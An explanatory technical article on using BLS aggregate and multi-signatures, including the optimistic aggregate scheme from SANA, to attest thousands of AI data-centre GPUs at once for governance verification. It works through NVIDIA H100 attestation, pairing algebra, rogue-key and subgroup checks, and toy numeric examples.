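# Aggregate signatures and multi-signatures for attesting thousands of AI chips at once

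## What an attestation report is and what it means to combine thousands of them

Remote attestation lets a computer or chip prove to a distant party what it is and which software it runs. The device signs a short statement about itself, called an attestation report, with a secret key whose authenticity its maker vouches for. Anyone who trusts the maker can check the signature without having to trust the device's owner. Phones and laptops have supported this for years, and the graphics processors (GPUs) in AI data centres now do too.

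Each chip produces its own report, with a signature and certificates. A large cluster can hold ten thousand chips or more, so a single round of checking can produce ten thousand reports. Cryptographers have several methods for combining that many signatures into one small object, or for checking them all in one calculation. Most of these methods were developed for other uses, such as chains of certificates and later blockchains, where thousands of participants sign at about the same time. How well they suit AI chips depends largely on what happens when a few chips don't answer as they should.

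The operator runs the cluster and has to submit to the check. The verifier checks the reports and is usually an outsider with no control over the machines. The aggregator is a machine that collects signatures and combines them for the verifier. It needs no secret key, and the verifier shouldn't have to trust it, since the operator may well own it.

### How a single accelerator attests

Much of what outsiders know about attestation on data-centre GPUs comes from reverse engineering. NVIDIA leaves many technical details of the H100's attestation process undocumented, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together by intercepting calls in the company's attestation tools and driver. The process has five steps.

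1. The verifier picks a nonce, a fresh random value, and sends it to the chip. A signed report that contains the nonce can't be older than the nonce, so nobody can replay last month's good report to cover for a bad state today.
2. The chip collects its measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration: a fixed-length fingerprint that comes out quite different if a single bit of the component changes. An H100 report contains 64 measurement records.
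3. The chip signs the nonce and the measurements with its attestation key. It derives this key by mixing a secret fused into the silicon with measurements of certain firmware.
4. The verifier checks that the attestation key belongs to a genuine chip. It follows a chain of five certificates, from the attestation certificate through certificates for the individual device, the provisioner and the model up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so that a compromised driver can't slip in a false one, and it queries an online NVIDIA service to learn whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
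5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of allowed hashes for those versions (the "golden measurements"), and goes through the records one by one. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

The certificate check can come before or after the chip generates its report, and the order doesn't affect the security of the procedure. Gu and colleagues describe a verifier that does the check before it asks for the report, while in *EnclaveX* (2026) the chip generates and signs its report before the check.

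Because the attestation key in step 3 depends on firmware, an update can give the same physical chip a new key and certificate. This affects anyone who keeps a list of chips' public keys.

NVIDIA built this system for a customer who rents a GPU and distrusts the company hosting it. The verifier runs inside the customer's own protected virtual machine, on the same server as the GPU. An outside inspector of an AI cluster has a harder job, because the distrusted party owns the hardware and can work on it for years. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its wiring, but an inspector can't exclude them so easily.

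### What current GPUs send

The messages follow the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the hardware-industry body DMTF. NVIDIA uses the measurements response message from SPDM 1.1 as the GPU's attestation report.

Under DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, the requester first agrees with the device on a protocol version and a set of algorithms. It fetches the device's certificates and normally sends a challenge, which the device must sign to prove that it holds the matching key. It then requests measurements. The request contains a 32-byte nonce, a flag that demands a signature, and a code that specifies either particular measurements or all of them. The response contains the measurement blocks, a second 32-byte random value that the device should choose itself, up to 1,024 bytes of free-form data, and a signature over the request and response together. In NVIDIA's reports,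 the free-form data identifies the driver and firmware.

The evidence leaves the server in nearly this raw form. Since October 2024, NVIDIA's remote verification service has expected an encoded copy of each device's SPDM request and response. In January 2025, NVIDIA added support for Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. Google Cloud's interface has fields for the same request and response, plus the certificate chain and the chip's unique identifier, driver version and firmware version. NVIDIA's current software kit can also attest GPUs outside confidential-computing mode, which shields a customer's data from the host. This is useful to an inspector because an operator training its own model on its own machines may have no reason to turn that mode on.

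NVIDIA lists the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) on the P-384 curve, with the hash function SHA-384, for firmware components in its switch systems. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* gives the same curve and hash for network devices. If the GPUs also use them, a hash takes 48 bytes and a signature takes 96.

On that assumption, the 64 measurement records, at about 55 bytes each, take up about 3,500 bytes. The two random values, the signature, the message headers and the free-form data bring the whole report to between 3.7 and 4.7 kilobytes. NVIDIA's programming interface allows for more. Its documentation page *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuAttestationReport* lists a buffer of 8,192 bytes for the report, and *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuCertificate* lists 5,120 bytes for the attestation certificate chain. With these limits,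 the reports and chains of ten thousand chips total at most about 133 megabytes per round. Less than one megabyte of that is signatures. A verifier could have predicted most of the rest, because chips of one model with the same firmware and settings should produce the same measurements.

### Why an outsider might want a single object

Several governance proposals would give outsiders an ongoing reason to check the state of AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which countries may go on using AI chips as long as supervisors can verify that nobody uses them for prohibited training. The treaty's technical body could restrict how chips operate, including the numerical precision of their calculations, and chips that no available method can verify would have to be switched off. *Mechanisms to Verify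 International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners record their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator. A verifier could use such a registry to learn which chips should produce reports, and attestation could show that each one has the required firmware and settings. Neither proposal requires compact evidence, and a data centre's network link can easily carry 133 megabytes. Compactness matters more to those who handle the evidence afterwards. Several governments may want to check it independently and keep it for years, with a new round every hour or every day. The operator may also want to inspect everything that leaves the building in case it reveals secrets, and a kilobyte or two is far easier to inspect than a hundred megabytes.

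NVIDIA already offers a kind of combined result. When a customer asks about several devices at once, its attestation service returns one overall token for the whole request and a separate token with the details for each device. NVIDIA says the service can handle data centres with thousands of GPUs. To produce the overall token, the service checks every report itself and signs its own conclusion, so anyone who relies on the token has to trust that NVIDIA's server checked the reports correctly. The server also collects the unique identity of every GPU it checks. A government that wants to verify a rival's chips, or to have its own chips verified, may object both to trusting the server and to letting it collect these identities. A cryptographic aggregate is built from the chips' own signatures, so any machine can assemble it. The chips' maker still has to vouch for their keys, and no scheme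 in this field removes that dependence.

Other designs bundle evidence without shrinking it. Intel (2026) offers a single workflow that attests a protected virtual machine together with its NVIDIA GPUs. IETF's *Composite Platform Attestation* (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body, covers machines with many attesting parts. An "Untrusted Collector" gathers the evidence from each part into a bundle, and a signed token contains a hash of each piece. The collector's role is close to the aggregator's, but the bundle still holds every piece of evidence, so it grows with every part added to the machine.

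### Signatures, elliptic curves and notation

A public-key signature scheme has three algorithms. Key generation produces a secret key x and a public key pk. Signing takes x and a message m and produces a signature σ. Verification takes pk, m and σ and accepts or rejects. The scheme is secure if an attacker who can obtain signatures on messages of their choice still can't produce a valid signature on a new message.

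The relevant schemes, apart from the post-quantum ones, use elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions (u, v) of an equation such as v² = u³ + au + b, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime, plus an extra point O that acts as zero. A geometric rule defines the sum P + Q of any two points P and Q. This addition obeys the usual laws, so the points form a group, and aP denotes the sum of a copies of P. Designers choose a base point P with qP = O for a large prime q, so multipliers that are equal modulo q give the same multiple of P.

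The cluster has n chips, numbered i = 1 to n. Chip i has a secret key x_i, which is a random number between 1 and q − 1, a public key pk_i = x_i P, and a signature σ_i. Computing x_i P from x_i takes a few hundred doublings and additions. Recovering x_i from x_i P is the discrete logarithm problem. The best published general method for an ordinary computer needs around √q steps, or about 2^192 for P-384. A large quantum computer would solve it quickly.

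Nearly everything about combining signatures rests on one property of this multiplication:

x_1 P + x_2 P = (x_1 + x_2) P

The sum of several public keys is the public key for the sum of their secret keys. For a set of n chips, the sum of their public keys is the aggregate public key, apk = pk_1 + … + pk_n. It is a single point, the same size as one chip's key, and anyone can compute it without knowing any secret key.

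ECDSA signatures don't add up in this way. For each signature, the signer draws a fresh random number k_i, derives a number r_i from the point k_i P, and computes s_i = (h + r_i x_i) / k_i modulo q, where h is the hash of the message. The signature is the pair (r_i, s_i). Every signer divides by a different secret random number, so the sum of two s-values is not a signature under pk_1 + pk_2 or any other useful key. In a Boneh–Lynn–Shacham (BLS) signature, the signer hashes the message to a curve point H(m) and multiplies it by x_i to get σ_i = x_i H(m). These signatures add just as public keys do, but checking the sum requires an additional operation called a pairing.

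### Four ways to treat many signatures

Four constructions have similar names but differ in their inputs and outputs. Writers on blockchains in particular often say "aggregate signature" when every signer has signed the same message.

| | What goes in | What comes out | What the verifier needs besides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate signature | n signatures under n keys, on messages m_1, …, m_n that may differ | one short signature | all n public keys and all n messages |
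| Multi-signature | contributions from n signers with n keys, all on one message m | one short signature | m and the signer set, from which it computes apk |
| Threshold signature | contributions from any t of the n holders of shares in one secret key | one ordinary signature | m and the single public key of the group |
| Batch verification | n separate signatures with their keys and messages | accept or reject for the whole batch, and no new signature | nothing further |

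The signer set is the list of chips whose signatures were combined. If the chips have a fixed numbering, the set can be encoded with one bit per chip, or 1,250 bytes for ten thousand chips.

A multi-signature suits a cluster in which every chip is in the same approved state, because all the chips can sign the same message. If some chips must sign different messages, the verifier needs an aggregate signature or a separate multi-signature for each message. BLS signers can work alone, and anyone can combine their signatures later, but multi-signatures on standard elliptic curves generally require the signers to exchange random values before they can finish signing.

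Batch verification leaves the signatures as they are, so it requires the least change to the chips. It saves the verifier computing time but doesn't save space.

Threshold signatures are a poor fit because an inspector wants to verify each chip individually. In an ordinary threshold scheme, the finished signature looks the same whichever t participants signed. The verifier could learn that at least 9,990 of 10,000 chips had signed, but not which ones were missing. The chips would also have to hold shares of one common secret, which somebody would have to distribute or the chips would have to generate together.

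### Ten thousand chips, ten of them failing

In an example cluster of n = 10,000 chips, the verifier starts a round by publishing one nonce for all of them. Of these chips, 9,990 run the approved firmware with the approved settings, and each signs the default message m_0, which every chip in an approved state should sign in that round. Six chips run outdated firmware, and each validly signs a report showing this. Three send nothing, and one returns a signature that does not verify.

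The default message m_0 could consist of the round's nonce, one hash over all the approved measurements, and the required settings. It leaves out the chip's identity because the public key that verifies a signature already identifies the chip. This also makes the shared nonce safe, since one chip can't pass off another's signature as its own. The verifier computes m_0 once, at the start of the round, from the maker's reference values. A valid signature on m_0 then replaces 64 separate comparisons with those values for that chip.

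NVIDIA's current reports couldn't serve as default messages without changes. Each chip includes its own random value in every response it signs, so even chips in exactly the same state sign different messages. ECDSA signatures also can't readily be added together. For these two reasons, a cluster of today's GPUs could not produce a multi-signature. The chips would need at least new firmware, and possibly new hardware to hold the new kind of key.

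The ten chips that cause the round to fail do so in three different ways, and NVIDIA's software records each one separately. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists one result for whether the report's signature verified and another for whether the measurements match the reference values. The oldest version of the list also has an entry for whether the software could fetch a report.

The six deviating chips' signatures are valid and show that those chips run old firmware, which the operator can probably fix in an afternoon. The verifier can only see this if it knows what those chips signed. Their signatures fail if the verifier checks them against the default message, m_0, just as random bytes would. Each deviating chip's message therefore has to be sent with its signature, though the default message doesn't need to be sent.

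Missing reports are harder to interpret. The three chips whose reports are missing may have broken down, which is routine in a cluster of this size. They may also be in another building or country, or the operator may have received their reports and decided not to pass them on.

The one invalid signature proves even less, because anybody can produce bytes that fail to verify. It could come from a transmission error, a clumsy forgery, a fault in the aggregator, or an honest chip with a recent firmware update, if the verifier still has the chip's old public key on file. An invalid signature can also do damage that a missing one can't, because if an aggregator adds it to 9,990 good ones without checking, the whole sum fails to verify.

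A dishonest operator can move chips between these categories, but only in some directions. It can make a deviating chip silent by discarding its report, and it can make any signature invalid by flipping a bit. It can't make a deviating or silent chip count as having signed m_0 without extracting that chip's secret key. If the registry lists 10,000 chips and 9,990 distinct keys have validly signed the default message, exactly ten chips remain to be explained, whether they appear as deviating, silent or invalid. The verifier needs to limit how many silent or invalid chips it accepts in a round, because an operator that knows the limit can hide up to that many deviating chips among them.

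## How BLS signatures are added together and checked

BLS signatures were designed to be short. Boneh, Lynn and Shacham (2001), in *Short signatures from the Weil pairing*, wanted a signature that a person could type in from a CD label or that would fit on a postage stamp. Theirs took about 160 bits, half the length of a standard signature of the time with similar security. Anyone can also add BLS signatures together, and two papers in 2003 used this property. Boneh, Gentry and colleagues, in *Aggregate and Verifiably Encrypted Signatures from Bilinear Maps*, introduced the aggregate signature for signers with different messages, intending it for certificate chains and internet routing. Boldyreva (2003), in *Threshold Signatures, Multisignatures and Blind Signatures*, independently built a multi-signature for signers who share one message, as the chips of a healthy cluster would.

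### What a pairing does

A pairing takes one point from each of two groups, G1 and G2, and returns an element of a third group, GT. All three groups have the same prime number of elements, q. Points in G1 and G2 add, while the elements of GT belong to a large finite field and multiply. Sakemi, Kanno and Wahby (2026), in *Pairing-Friendly Curves*, require two properties of a pairing. The first is bilinearity. For any P in G1, any Q in G2 and any whole numbers a and b,

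e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)^(ab)

The second is non-degeneracy, which means the result is 1 only when one of the two points is O, the zero point. This rules out a useless map that always returns 1.

The rest of the algebra uses only two rules, both of which follow from bilinearity. A multiplier can move from one argument of the pairing to the other, so e(aP, Q) = e(P, aQ). A sum in either argument becomes a product of pairings, so e(P_1 + P_2, Q) = e(P_1, Q) · e(P_2, Q).

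Someone who sees only aP and bQ can therefore compute e(P, Q)^(ab) without learning a or b. The result lies in GT, so nobody can use it as an input to the pairing or convert it to the point abQ. A pairing therefore lets people check a product of hidden numbers but doesn't help them forge one.

Standard curves such as P-384 don't have a usable pairing. If a curve's coordinates are numbers modulo a prime p, the pairing's results lie in a field with p^k elements, where k is the curve's embedding degree. k must be large enough to make discrete logarithms in that field hard to compute, but small enough to keep the arithmetic feasible. On P-384, k is astronomically large. Designers therefore have to construct suitable curves deliberately, and the most widely used is BLS12-381, with k = 12 and a 381-bit p. The "BLS" in its name stands for Barreto, Lynn and Scott, who described this family of curves,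 whereas BLS signatures are named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham.

### One chip's signature

Boneh, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *BLS Signatures*, a draft specification, set out the scheme in three steps.

1. **Key generation.** The chip derives a secret key x between 1 and q − 1 from at least 32 bytes of secret material, and computes its public key pk = xP, where P is the base point of G1. The same material always gives the same key. A chip could therefore derive x from its fused secret and firmware measurements, much as an H100 derives its attestation key today.
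2. **Signing.** The chip hashes the message m to a point H(m) in G2 and computes σ = xH(m).
3. **Verification.** The verifier computes H(m) and accepts if e(P, σ) = e(pk, H(m)).

A genuine signature passes because the multiplier x can change sides:

e(P, σ) = e(P, xH(m)) = e(xP, H(m)) = e(pk, H(m))

A forger would have to compute xH(m) from P, pk and H(m). This is a version of the computational Diffie–Hellman problem, which nobody knows how to solve on these curves with an ordinary computer. Because the pairing is non-degenerate, each key has exactly one valid signature on each message.

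H(m) has to be a point that nobody knows how to write as a multiple of Q, the base point of G2. Suppose a programmer instead hashed m to a number h and used hQ as the point. One genuine signature would then be xhQ, and dividing by the known h would give xQ. Anyone could then sign any other message by multiplying xQ by that message's hash. Boneh, Lynn and Shacham hashed the message to a candidate coordinate, tested whether the curve had a point there, and tried again if it didn't, which takes about two attempts on average.

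BLS signing uses no random numbers. This avoids a risk in ECDSA, where a faulty random number generator can expose a signer's secret key by producing the same number for two different messages. A chip that uses BLS still needs unpredictable input to generate its key.

### Adding the signatures

Take n chips with messages m_1 to m_n. The aggregator adds their signatures to get σ = σ_1 + … + σ_n, and the verifier accepts if

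e(P, σ) = e(pk_1, H(m_1)) · … · e(pk_n, H(m_n))

The derivation applies the two rules in turn. The pairing of a sum becomes a product of pairings, and then each secret key moves to the other side:

e(P, σ_1 + … + σ_n)
= e(P, σ_1) · … · e(P, σ_n)
= e(P, x_1 H(m_1)) · … · e(P, x_n H(m_n))
= e(x_1 P, H(m_1)) · … · e(x_n P, H(m_n))
= e(pk_1, H(m_1)) · … · e(pk_n, H(m_n))

This check takes n + 1 pairings, while checking n signatures separately takes 2n. For ten thousand chips, that is 10,001 pairings instead of 20,000. Aggregation therefore saves only about half of the pairings, though it saves a great deal of space.

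When every chip signs the same message m, the second argument is the same in every pairing on the right. The rule about sums then works in reverse and merges them all into one:

e(pk_1, H(m)) · … · e(pk_n, H(m)) = e(pk_1 + … + pk_n, H(m)) = e(apk, H(m))

The verifier only has to check that e(P, σ) = e(apk, H(m)). This takes two pairings however many chips have signed, plus n − 1 additions of public keys, each much faster than a pairing. In the example cluster, 9,990 chips sign the default message m_0, so the verifier does 9,989 additions. If it stores the sum of all 10,000 registered keys, it can subtract the other ten keys instead.

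The two-pairing check is safe only if the verifier has evidence that whoever registered each key knows the matching secret key. Otherwise an attacker could register a key designed to cancel out the others. The draft offers three defences against this attack. When the reports fall into a few groups, and all reports in a group share the same message, the verifier needs one pairing per group plus one more.

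Signatures can be added in any order, so a server could add up the signatures of its eight GPUs, a rack could add up its servers' totals, and one machine could add up the racks' totals. The set of signers doesn't have to be known beforehand either. An earlier scheme by Micali, Ohta and Reyzin required three rounds of communication and a list of signers fixed in advance, but Boldyreva's scheme removed both requirements. If a chip in a large cluster fails partway through a round, the others don't have to start again, because the aggregator can leave it out of the sum and the signer set.

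### An example with three chips

A toy version with small numbers shows the algebra but provides no security. The number a, modulo 11, stands for the point aP or aQ, so both base points are 1 and any multiple of 11 is zero. The pairing is e(a, b) = 2^(ab) modulo 23. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so exponents can also be reduced modulo 11.

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
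|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2, modulo 23 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The three chips have secret keys 3, 5 and 7. Their public keys are 3P, 5P and 7P, which in this toy example are also the numbers 3, 5 and 7.

Suppose first that all three sign one message with H(m) = 4. Their signatures are 3 × 4 = 12, 5 × 4 = 20 and 7 × 4 = 28, which are 1, 9 and 6 modulo 11. The aggregate signature is 1 + 9 + 6 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. The aggregate public key is 3 + 5 + 7 = 15, which is 4. The left side of the check is e(1, 5) = 2^5 = 9. The right side is e(4, 4) = 2^16, which is also 9 because 16 is 5 modulo 11, so the verifier accepts.

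Suppose the chips now sign three different messages, with hashes 4, 2 and 6. The signatures are 12, 10 and 42, which are 1, 10 and 9 modulo 11. They add up to 20, which is 9 modulo 11. The left side of the check is 2^9 = 6 modulo 23. The right side is the product of three pairings, which are 2^12 = 2, 2^10 = 12 and 2^42 = 6 modulo 23. Their product is 144, which is also 6 modulo 23, so the verifier accepts again.

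If the third chip in the first case sends 9 instead of 6, the aggregate becomes 19, which reduces to 8, and the left side becomes 2^8 = 3. The right side is still 9, so the check fails for all three chips, although two of them signed correctly. The verifier can't tell from the total which chip is at fault, because the total would be the same if the first chip had sent 4 instead of 1, or if the second had sent 1 instead of 9.

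Anyone can read the secret keys off the public keys in this example, but on BLS12-381, where q is a 255-bit number, they would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem.

### What a valid aggregate proves

Boneh, Gentry and colleagues define security through a game. The attacker gets one honest signer's public key, chooses all the other keys, and may obtain the honest signer's signature on any messages. It wins if it produces a valid aggregate that pairs the honest key with a message the honest signer never signed. Boneh and colleagues prove that winning is hard if the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, all the messages differ, and the hash behaves like a random function.

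The proof's upper limit on an attacker's chance of success rises with the size of the cluster and the number of signatures the attacker has seen. For a chip that signs every hour for a year in a cluster of ten thousand, that limit is about 51,000 times the chance of solving the Diffie–Hellman problem directly. This is a weakness of the proof more than of the scheme, since nobody has published an attack that exploits the gap.

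Boldyreva states a similar theorem for one common message, provided that attackers must prove they know their secret keys when they register. For a cluster of 10,000 chips, the theorem means that an operator who has extracted the secret keys of 9,999 still can't make it look as if the last chip signed m_0.

To check an aggregate signature, the verifier needs every message, every public key and the exact signer set. If the aggregator adds a chip's signature but leaves the chip out of the signer set, the check fails. In a cluster, these requirements add little data per round, because the verifier can get the public keys once from a registry and can work out m_0 itself. The 9,990 matching reports then require only a 96-byte signature and a 1,250-byte signer set each round, whereas separate BLS signatures would take about 959,000 bytes. The reports from the six deviating chips add to this total.

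An aggregate can be valid even if some of the signatures the aggregator received were invalid. In the toy example, the first chip could send 3 instead of 1 and the second 7 instead of 9. The errors cancel, so the total is still 5. This doesn't harm the aggregate, because it passes only if it equals the sum of the correct signatures. The errors would matter to anyone who wanted to keep the individual signatures as evidence.

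An aggregator can keep invalid signatures out of the sum by checking each one before adding it, as Boldyreva suggests. An outside verifier can't rely on this check when the operator runs the aggregator.

### Sizes, and why public keys should be the short ones

The coordinates of points in G1 are numbers modulo p, a 381-bit number, so each fits into 48 bytes with three bits to spare. An encoder stores only the first coordinate and uses one spare bit to show which of the two possible second coordinates is meant. According to the slides *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (Sakemi, 2026), one of the remaining bits marks the compressed format and the other marks the zero point. G2 lies on a related curve whose coordinates are pairs of such numbers, so its compressed points take 96 bytes.

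Designers can put the public keys in either group, and the signatures go in the other.

| Variant | Public key | Signature | 10,000 public keys and one aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short public keys | 48 bytes | 96 bytes | 480,096 bytes |
| Short signatures | 96 bytes | 48 bytes | 960,048 bytes |

Boneh, Bradley and colleagues recommend short public keys for aggregation because n signers have n keys but only one combined signature. Even with two signers, the keys and signature take 192 bytes in the short-key variant, compared with 240 in the short-signature variant.

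This argument is weaker for a verifier that already has the keys, since short signatures would save it 48 bytes per round. But short keys lie on the curve with simpler arithmetic, so adding thousands of them is faster, which seems more important than saving 48 bytes.

At 96 bytes, the aggregate is as long as a single ECDSA signature on P-384, but it is less secure. Breaking P-384 takes about 2^192 steps, while Sakemi and colleagues put BLS12-381 at about 126 bits, or 2^126 steps. They note that even a small improvement in the known attacks would make BLS12-381 unsuitable for the usual 128-bit level. An attack published in 2016 had already cut the security of an older pairing curve, which many libraries had adopted, from 128 bits to about 100. A chip maker that wants to stay at P-384's level has no obvious alternative, because Sakemi and colleagues recommend no curve at 192 bits. Their choice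 for 256 bits, BLS48-581, has points of 73 bytes in one group and 584 in the other.

### Points that a verifier must reject

Some strings of 48 or 96 bytes decode to points that are on the curve but outside G1 or G2, which no honest signer would produce. Only about one in 2^126 points on the first curve is in G1, and about one in 2^507 on the second is in G2. A verifier can test a point by multiplying it by q, which gives O only if the point is in the right group. Faster tests also exist.

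Boneh, Bradley and colleagues require this subgroup check on signatures, although some existing implementations skip it. The pairing is usually undefined for points outside the right groups, and software may return unpredictable results that let forgeries through. Even if the pairing works on such points, an attacker can add a point T from outside G2 for which e(P, T) = 1 to a valid signature σ. Then σ + T also passes, so one signature has many valid forms. An operator could send two governments different bytes for the same round, making it harder for them to confirm that they hold the same evidence.

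The zero point O is a worse problem as a public key. Its secret key is 0, so its signature on every message is O, which passes the check because both sides equal 1. Adding O to a sum leaves the sum unchanged, so if an operator registered O as a chip's key, the aggregator could list that chip as having signed m_0 in every round, even if the chip didn't exist.

The draft therefore rejects O as a key. It also rejects a set of keys that add up to O, as 4 and 7 would in the toy example. A cancelling pair inside a larger set would pass this second test. But if registering a key requires proving knowledge of its secret key, only someone who holds both secret keys can create such a pair, and they could sign for both chips anyway.

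These checks add little work because the verifier can check each public key once, at registration, and store the result. In each later round, it only has to check the aggregate signature and the sum of the keys.

### Where the specification stands

BLS signatures are widely used, although their specification is still a draft. Ethereum's consensus layer and Filecoin, both blockchain projects, use the BLS12-381 curve, and several maintained software libraries support it. The draft comes from the Crypto Forum Research Group (CFRG), part of the Internet Research Task Force, a research organisation that works alongside the IETF and doesn't set standards itself.

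The draft *BLS Signatures* (Boneh, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2022) reached version 05 in June 2022 and expired that December. According to slides from an IETF meeting, work resumed after Boneh authorised John Bradley to take it up. Version 06 followed in November 2025. At a CFRG meeting that month (CFRG, 2025), several participants said that other internet specifications needed the document. One of them, Christopher Patton, wanted it even if the move to post-quantum cryptography made it short-lived.

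Version 07 is dated 6 July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it. CFRG's *Crypto Forum Research Group Research Group Status*, from the same month, lists it as an active draft that has not reached last call, the final round of comments within the group. Its intended status is Informational, and it still lacks test vectors, the worked examples that programmers use to check their code. The companion draft on curves is further along. In July, Sakemi proposed opening its last call in October 2026. A chip maker could build BLS signing into its hardware from these documents today, but the details might change after the chips have shipped.

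## Combining reports that do not all say the same thing

The two-pairing check works only if every chip signs exactly the same bytes. If each report contains a serial number, a verifier checking ten thousand chips needs 10,001 pairings.

Designers can avoid most of this work by changing what the chips sign. A few chips will still report something different, such as old firmware. A signature scheme from 2016 handles these exceptions with one extra pairing for each different message.

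### Designing a report that every healthy chip can sign

The default message m_0 leaves out the chip's identity, so serial numbers don't make the messages differ. The nonce, the chip's own random value, and the measurements need more thought, as do the restart counters or recent event logs that other designs might add.

The whole cluster has to use the same nonce, so the verifier knows less precisely when each chip signed. From a single aggregate, it learns only that every chip signed between the release of the nonce and the arrival of the aggregate, and that window must be long enough for the slowest chip. With individual nonces, the verifier could challenge one chip at a random moment and require an answer within a second.

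If the window is long, an operator could put half the chips into the approved state, collect their signatures, and then do the same with the other half while the first half went back to forbidden work. If the window is too short for such a switch, a shared nonce is better than separate challenges at different times, because all the chips have to be in the approved state at once.

A nonce also proves freshness only to someone who knows that the operator couldn't have predicted it. A government that receives the evidence a week later can't tell whether the verifier leaked the nonce to the operator in advance. If several governments want to rely on the same round, each can contribute a random value, and the round's nonce can be a hash of all these values. Each government then knows that nobody could have computed the nonce before it contributed its value.

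The chip's own random value must also be removed. Without it, whoever sends the nonce can choose the entire text that the chip signs. This is harmless if the chip's key only ever signs messages in one fixed format, with a label that no other protocol uses, but dangerous if the key also signs bare numbers from strangers.

Measurements can differ even among healthy chips, for example when an operator is halfway through a firmware update and the verifier accepts both versions. To handle this, the verifier can publish a list of approved configurations along with the nonce. Each chip compares its own measurements with the list and, if it finds a match, signs a hash of the entire list instead of its own measurements. Because the chip now does the comparison that the verifier used to do, the comparison code must be part of the firmware that the verifier trusts.

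The verifier also no longer learns which approved version each chip runs. If someone later discovers a flaw in one of those versions, the stored evidence won't show which chips were running it. A verifier that needs this information can treat each approved version as a separate message. With three versions, that takes two more pairings and about 2,500 bytes to record which chip signed which message.

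Counters and logs differ from chip to chip, and they need to be signed because the operator could otherwise edit them. The simplest solution is for each chip to produce two signatures, one on m_0 for the aggregate and one on the nonce together with a hash of its log. The operator stores the logs and the second signatures, and the verifier requests both for, say, fifty chips chosen at random. It doesn't see the other 9,950 logs in that round.

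A hash tree can instead tie every log to the common message:

1. Each chip sends a hash of its log to the aggregator.
2. The aggregator hashes these values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains.
3. It sends each chip the root and the 14 hashes that connect the chip's log to the root.
4. Each chip checks this connection and signs m_0 together with the root.

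All healthy chips again sign the same bytes, and the operator can't alter any log afterwards without changing the root. The verifier can later ask for any chip's log and check it with 14 hashes (672 bytes). But this adds a second exchange of messages to every round, during which more chips can drop out.

Some existing systems combine evidence in a way that makes aggregation harder. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a computing network whose servers attest themselves about every 72 minutes. Each server puts its GPU's attestation report and details of the machine into a free field of the Intel processor's signed report. One signature then covers all of this evidence, but every server signs a different message.

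### Optimistic aggregate signatures

The hash of the approved list comes from research on networks of small connected devices, such as the sensors and door controls in a building. In July 2016, Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues proposed collecting Boldyreva's multi-signatures through a tree of aggregators (*Toward a Secure and Scalable Attestation*). Their simulation attested 50,000 devices in about 5.3 seconds, but all the devices had to be alike. Three months later, the same group removed this restriction in a protocol called SANA (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, *SANA*, 2016).

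SANA uses what its designers call an optimistic aggregate signature. It is optimistic in that it expects most signers to sign the default message, m_0, and lists only the exceptions. It consists of the sum σ of all the signatures and, for each other message m_j, the set S_j of chips that signed it. Nobody has to list the chips that signed m_0, because the verifier can find their combined key by subtraction. It starts from apk, the sum of all registered keys, and takes away the keys of every chip that did something else:

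apk_0 = apk − (the keys of all silent chips) − apk_1 − … − apk_k

Here apk_j is the sum of the keys in S_j, and k is the number of other messages. The verifier accepts if

e(P, σ) = e(apk_0, H(m_0)) · e(apk_1, H(m_1)) · … · e(apk_k, H(m_k))

This is the general check for different messages, with all the pairings that share a message merged into one. It takes k + 2 pairings, no matter how many chips signed each message. An aggregator combines two of these aggregates by adding their sums and merging their lists.

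Ambrosin and colleagues prove that forging such a signature is as hard as a version of the Diffie–Hellman problem, provided that signers prove they know their secret keys. This requirement keeps out rogue keys. The verifier must also check that every key it subtracts belongs to a registered chip. The toy cluster from the previous section shows why. Its H(m_0) is 4, and its public keys are 3, 5 and 7, so apk is 15, or 4 modulo 11.

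Suppose an operator picks the secret key 6 and reports a silent chip with the public key 4 − 6 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11, though no chip has that key. The verifier subtracts 9 from 4 and gets −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the operator knows the secret key for apk_0. Signing m_0 with that secret key gives 6 × 4 = 24, which is 2 modulo 11. The left side of the check is 2^2 = 4, and the right side is 2^24, which is also 4 modulo 23. The verifier concludes that three chips signed m_0, though none did. To prevent this, the lists can identify chips by registry number instead of by key.

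### The example cluster

If the six deviating chips in the example cluster run the same old version, they all sign the same message m_1, because their reports no longer contain anything specific to one chip. The aggregator checks each signature, discards the invalid one, and lists the chip that sent it with the three that sent nothing.

The verifier then needs three pairings: one for σ, one for m_0 and one for m_1. It computes apk_0 and apk_1 with ten additions and subtractions of keys, since it already has the sum of all 10,000. The data it receives is small:

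| Item | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Aggregate signature | 96 |
| Hash of the old firmware's measurements | 48 |
| Numbers of the six deviating chips | 12 |
| Numbers of the four chips missing from the sum | 8 |
| Total | 164 |

A few more bytes would mark where each list begins. The signer set with one bit per chip took 1,250 bytes, so a list of two-byte chip numbers is shorter when fewer than 625 chips are exceptions. If the six deviating chips ran six different versions, the verifier would need eight pairings and 404 bytes.

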